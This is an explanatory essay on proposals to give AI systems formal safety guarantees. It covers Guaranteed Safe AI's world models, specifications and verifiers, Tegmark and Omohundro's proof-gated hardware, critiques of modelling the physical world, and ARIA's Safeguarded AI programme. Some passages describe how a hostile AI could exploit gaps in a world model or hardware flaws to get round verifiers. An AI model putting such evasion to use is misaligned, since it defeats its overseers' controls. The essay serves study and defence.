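A proposal to extend formal verification to AI systems that could cause catastrophes depends even more on accurate models of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show in advance that serious harm is very unlikely, and quantify the risk, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They want this to work even for systems more intelligent than people.

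### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts: a world model (corresponding to E in the braking example), a safety specification (corresponding to Φ) and a verifier. The verifier takes the world model, the specification and the AI system, and produces either a proof that the system always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. If the road is wet on 10% of days, the model can include that probability (Bayesian uncertainty). If nobody knows how often the brakes will deliver only 3 m/s per second instead of 4, the model can allow both rates without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must cover both (Knightian uncertainty). The controller then has to keep v² ≤ 6d instead of v² ≤ 8d. The guarantee then holds on a wet road, but the car drives more cautiously on a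 dry one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing a range of behaviour rather than predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to cover the whole range.

For a general-purpose AI system, the specification may have to define harm. Under the proposal's starting definition, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a car is heading towards a wall, and a crash scores 0, a safe stop 0.9 and the default 0.8. Accelerating from 50 metres away at 20 m/s is harmful, because braking would have prevented the crash. Accelerating from 10 metres away at 40 m/s is not, because the car would crash anyway. Someone still has to choose the scores and the default, and the world model has to predict what each alternative would have led to.

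Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. An audit with Petri would rank low on both scales, since one language model generates the environment and another judges the result from a description in ordinary language. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models of aircraft and cars at level 4 or 5, where level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. This seems too generous, because one of their examples is work by Fremont and colleagues, who concluded that their own car simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees.

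### Eleven levels of verification

The verifier has its own scale. Dalrymple and colleagues don't grade the systems in the right-hand column, so the matches are approximate:

| Level | What the verifier does | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | |
| 1 | Ad hoc testing | Student projects on the seL4 kernel |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | The fixed tests of a programming benchmark |
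| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template | TaxiNet's random scenes |
| 4 | A search that uses the system's responses to choose the next test | Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X |
| 5 | A search that also uses the system's internal state | Attacks that use an image classifier's weights |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | Random starts for the braking car |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | |
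| 8 | Level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | Random starts, with the formula below |
| 9 | A sound limit on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero | Model checking, network solvers, seL4 |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The proof about the braking car |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Simulation covers most of the scale. In the braking example, the expected share of the 1,441 starting states that N random draws miss is

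(1 − 1/1441)^N

which is 12.5% after 3,000 draws and 0.1% after 10,000. This gives random simulation a claim to level 8, although level 8 strictly also requires a search that uses the system's internals. Nobody could write such a formula for TaxiNet's camera images. Simulation can't reach level 9 unless it runs every case, because a limit that holds with 95% confidence is not certain to hold.

Model checking and theorem proving both reach level 9, although in the braking example model checking covered 2,211 states and theorem proving covered every real speed. The scale grades the guarantee relative to the world model, so it doesn't measure how much of the world the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, and level 10 isn't necessary, because a few hundred lines of code can check the proof.

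### A machine that makes DNA

One of the paper's eight examples concerns machines that make DNA to order. Researchers use them to develop medicines, but someone could also try to make a dangerous virus. The three parts are:

- **Specification:** the machine rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and accepts those that benefit health.
- **World model:** the relationship between molecular structure and disease.
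- **Verifier:** for each requested sequence, a check that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. In the example, an AI "bioengineering agent" does this.

The specification has to mention useful sequences because a machine that rejected every order would be safe but useless. The world model is much harder to supply than the specification because nobody has a general way to calculate how a new sequence would affect the human body.

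Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Other supporters suggest requiring approval from a safety committee. The committee would attach a digital signature to each approved sequence, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The specification becomes

□ (make(x) → signed(x))

The world model now has to describe the machine's processor and software, and what an attacker could do to them, but no longer any biology. Engineers could then try to prove that the software never starts a job without checking the signature, much as the seL4 team proved properties of its kernel.

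The approval itself can be a mistake. The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a signature and that nobody opens the machine and bypasses the processor. Mathematicians have not proved that signatures made with the methods in common use are impossible to forge.

### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

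In this plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets requirements people have set. Hardware runs a program only if its proof is valid, and sensors erase the hardware's cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it. The AI that writes the proof can be untrustworthy, even hostile, as long as it doesn't also write the proof checker. A checker for Metamath, a simple proof language, can be written in 300 lines of Python.

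Tegmark and Omohundro expect large neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they want other software to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Their plan depends heavily on this step, and nobody has publicly done it for a large language model. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, leave open how developers build the AI system. They also recommend combining guarantees with testing and other safeguards.

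The "only path" argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find.

Checking every path through the braking controller's 2,211 states either proves that the car is safe or finds a counterexample. But if the axioms describe the car and don't specify whether the wall can move, no proof of safety exists, because the wall moves in some models of those axioms. The real wall doesn't move, so even a superintelligent opponent couldn't exploit the missing axiom. The lack of a proof may therefore mean only that someone left out a relevant fact. A proof can also exist but be too long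 for anyone to find, and a proof from false axioms guarantees nothing about the real car.

The argument works best for digital systems that engineers can describe completely. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy specification is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. For an AI system that acts in the physical world, the theorem does not establish that the axioms are true or that they include everything that matters.

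### Modelling the physical world

In 2024, critics of both papers pointed out that no car or drone comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be very valuable. Even where engineers use formal methods, as on Mars landers, they prove properties of the software, not that the craft will land safely.

Critics mainly object that nobody can model the physical world closely enough to provide such guarantees. Predicting what a new virus would do might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells.

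Supporters reply that engineers can verify narrower properties, such as whether a DNA synthesis machine checks for a committee's signature before making a sequence. This answers the objection for the machine, but it changes what is guaranteed. The proof shows that the machine makes only what the committee has approved, and biologists still have to judge whether those products are harmless.

Another reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. No algorithm can verify every possible program, but engineers only need to verify the programs they write. The seL4 team designed its kernel to be easy to verify. If a program contains a search that may take an unpredictable amount of time, its designer can add a time limit and a safe fallback, then prove that the program always responds in time. However, nobody designed human bodies, economies or other people's software to be verifiable.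 To prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, someone would need an exact description of that database, including the bug.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. One is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is inconclusive because a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The attacker's model may also consist of billions of weights that nobody can audit.

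They also reply, largely correctly, that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. Simulation failed in the same way when the self-driving car came much closer to the pedestrian dummy on the track than it had in the simulator. Tests on the real system avoid this problem, but only for the conditions tested.

Their remaining reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

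(1 − ε)^n

Suppose each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million. The formula then guarantees a 92% probability of safety for a day, but a probability near zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. By the 3/N rule, confirming such a low rate by observation alone would take about 300 years without an error.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if they appear. Shorter periods help if engineers use the time to correct the model, but not by themselves, because 365 one-day guarantees multiply to the same probability as a one-year guarantee. Conservative models can also help, but they rule out useful actions along with dangerous ones, as a monitor based on the first ACAS X theorem would have done.

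### Unknown starting points

Critics also object that even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Collecting such data can be extremely hard. In 2024, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

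This objection is stronger against simulation than against proof, because each simulated run needs a definite starting state, while a proof can cover a range of them. The proof about the braking car assumes only that v² ≤ 2bd, not an exact speed and distance, and the ACAS X proof covers every way of complying with an advisory. But both proofs needed an invariant, and nobody knows an invariant that would show a new molecule is harmless to every human body.

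### When something searches for the gap

Supporters of guarantees often point to bridges, which engineers build reliably without simulating every atom. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI systems could follow the same design rules and prove that they had done so.

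Critics reply that bridge design rules are meant for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses. An AI system that optimises against a world model could similarly find a situation in which the model is wrong. An error rate measured under ordinary conditions would then be of little use, because the system would be steering towards the errors.

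This problem affects every method, but it is worst for random testing, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs from the tester's distribution. A proof still covers every input that the model allows, so the attacker has to find something outside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have done this, breaking into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading the same cells can change the data in neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule this out.

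### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Dalrymple led the programme, which has £59 million in backing according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

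In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explains that it expected many of the AI capabilities it had planned to pay for to arrive soon anyway. It moved the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA mainly wants to use AI to produce verified software and infrastructure, whereas the 2024 proposal was to put powerful AI behind a verifier.

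The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on the same formal model. One planned component is a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new claim. Another is a language that can model software, continuous motion, chance and neural networks together. Specifications written in it could, for example, limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA also funded six teams to study social questions, such as how the people affected by a system should help decide what risk is acceptable.

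Ammann's case for starting with cybersecurity rests partly on HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

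A proof about a system's design may not hold for the actual machine, which could have a defect or a hidden back door. This objection doesn't apply to tests, because they run on the machine itself. The programme has also considered this problem, and Ammann lists as an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system they have.

ARIA has so far reported mostly funding and plans. When it announced the change of leadership, ARIA said it still had to develop its tools into open, usable infrastructure. As of May 2026, it had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann defines success as credible demonstrations on important systems by then.

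### The 2024 predictions

In 2024, supporters of provable safety relayed a forecast from researchers in the field that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. This has largely come true, as the AI-written proofs about the xv6 operating system and the Riemann Hypothesis show. The supporters also expected this ability to lead quickly to many applications in safety. So far, the clearest results are in software and mathematics, where people can state all or nearly all of the assumptions.

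The critics agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, but they expected modelling and specification to remain the main difficulties. Cases such as the flawed crash-safety theorem about xv6 support that expectation.

But the critics also predicted that AI would greatly help formal verification counter serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if ever. That already looks too pessimistic for cyber-attacks, given how quickly agents helped to verify xv6, though the prediction still stands for engineered viruses and other physical threats. ARIA lists energy grids and medical devices among the possible applications, and a guarantee for either would have to rest on measurements as well as proofs.
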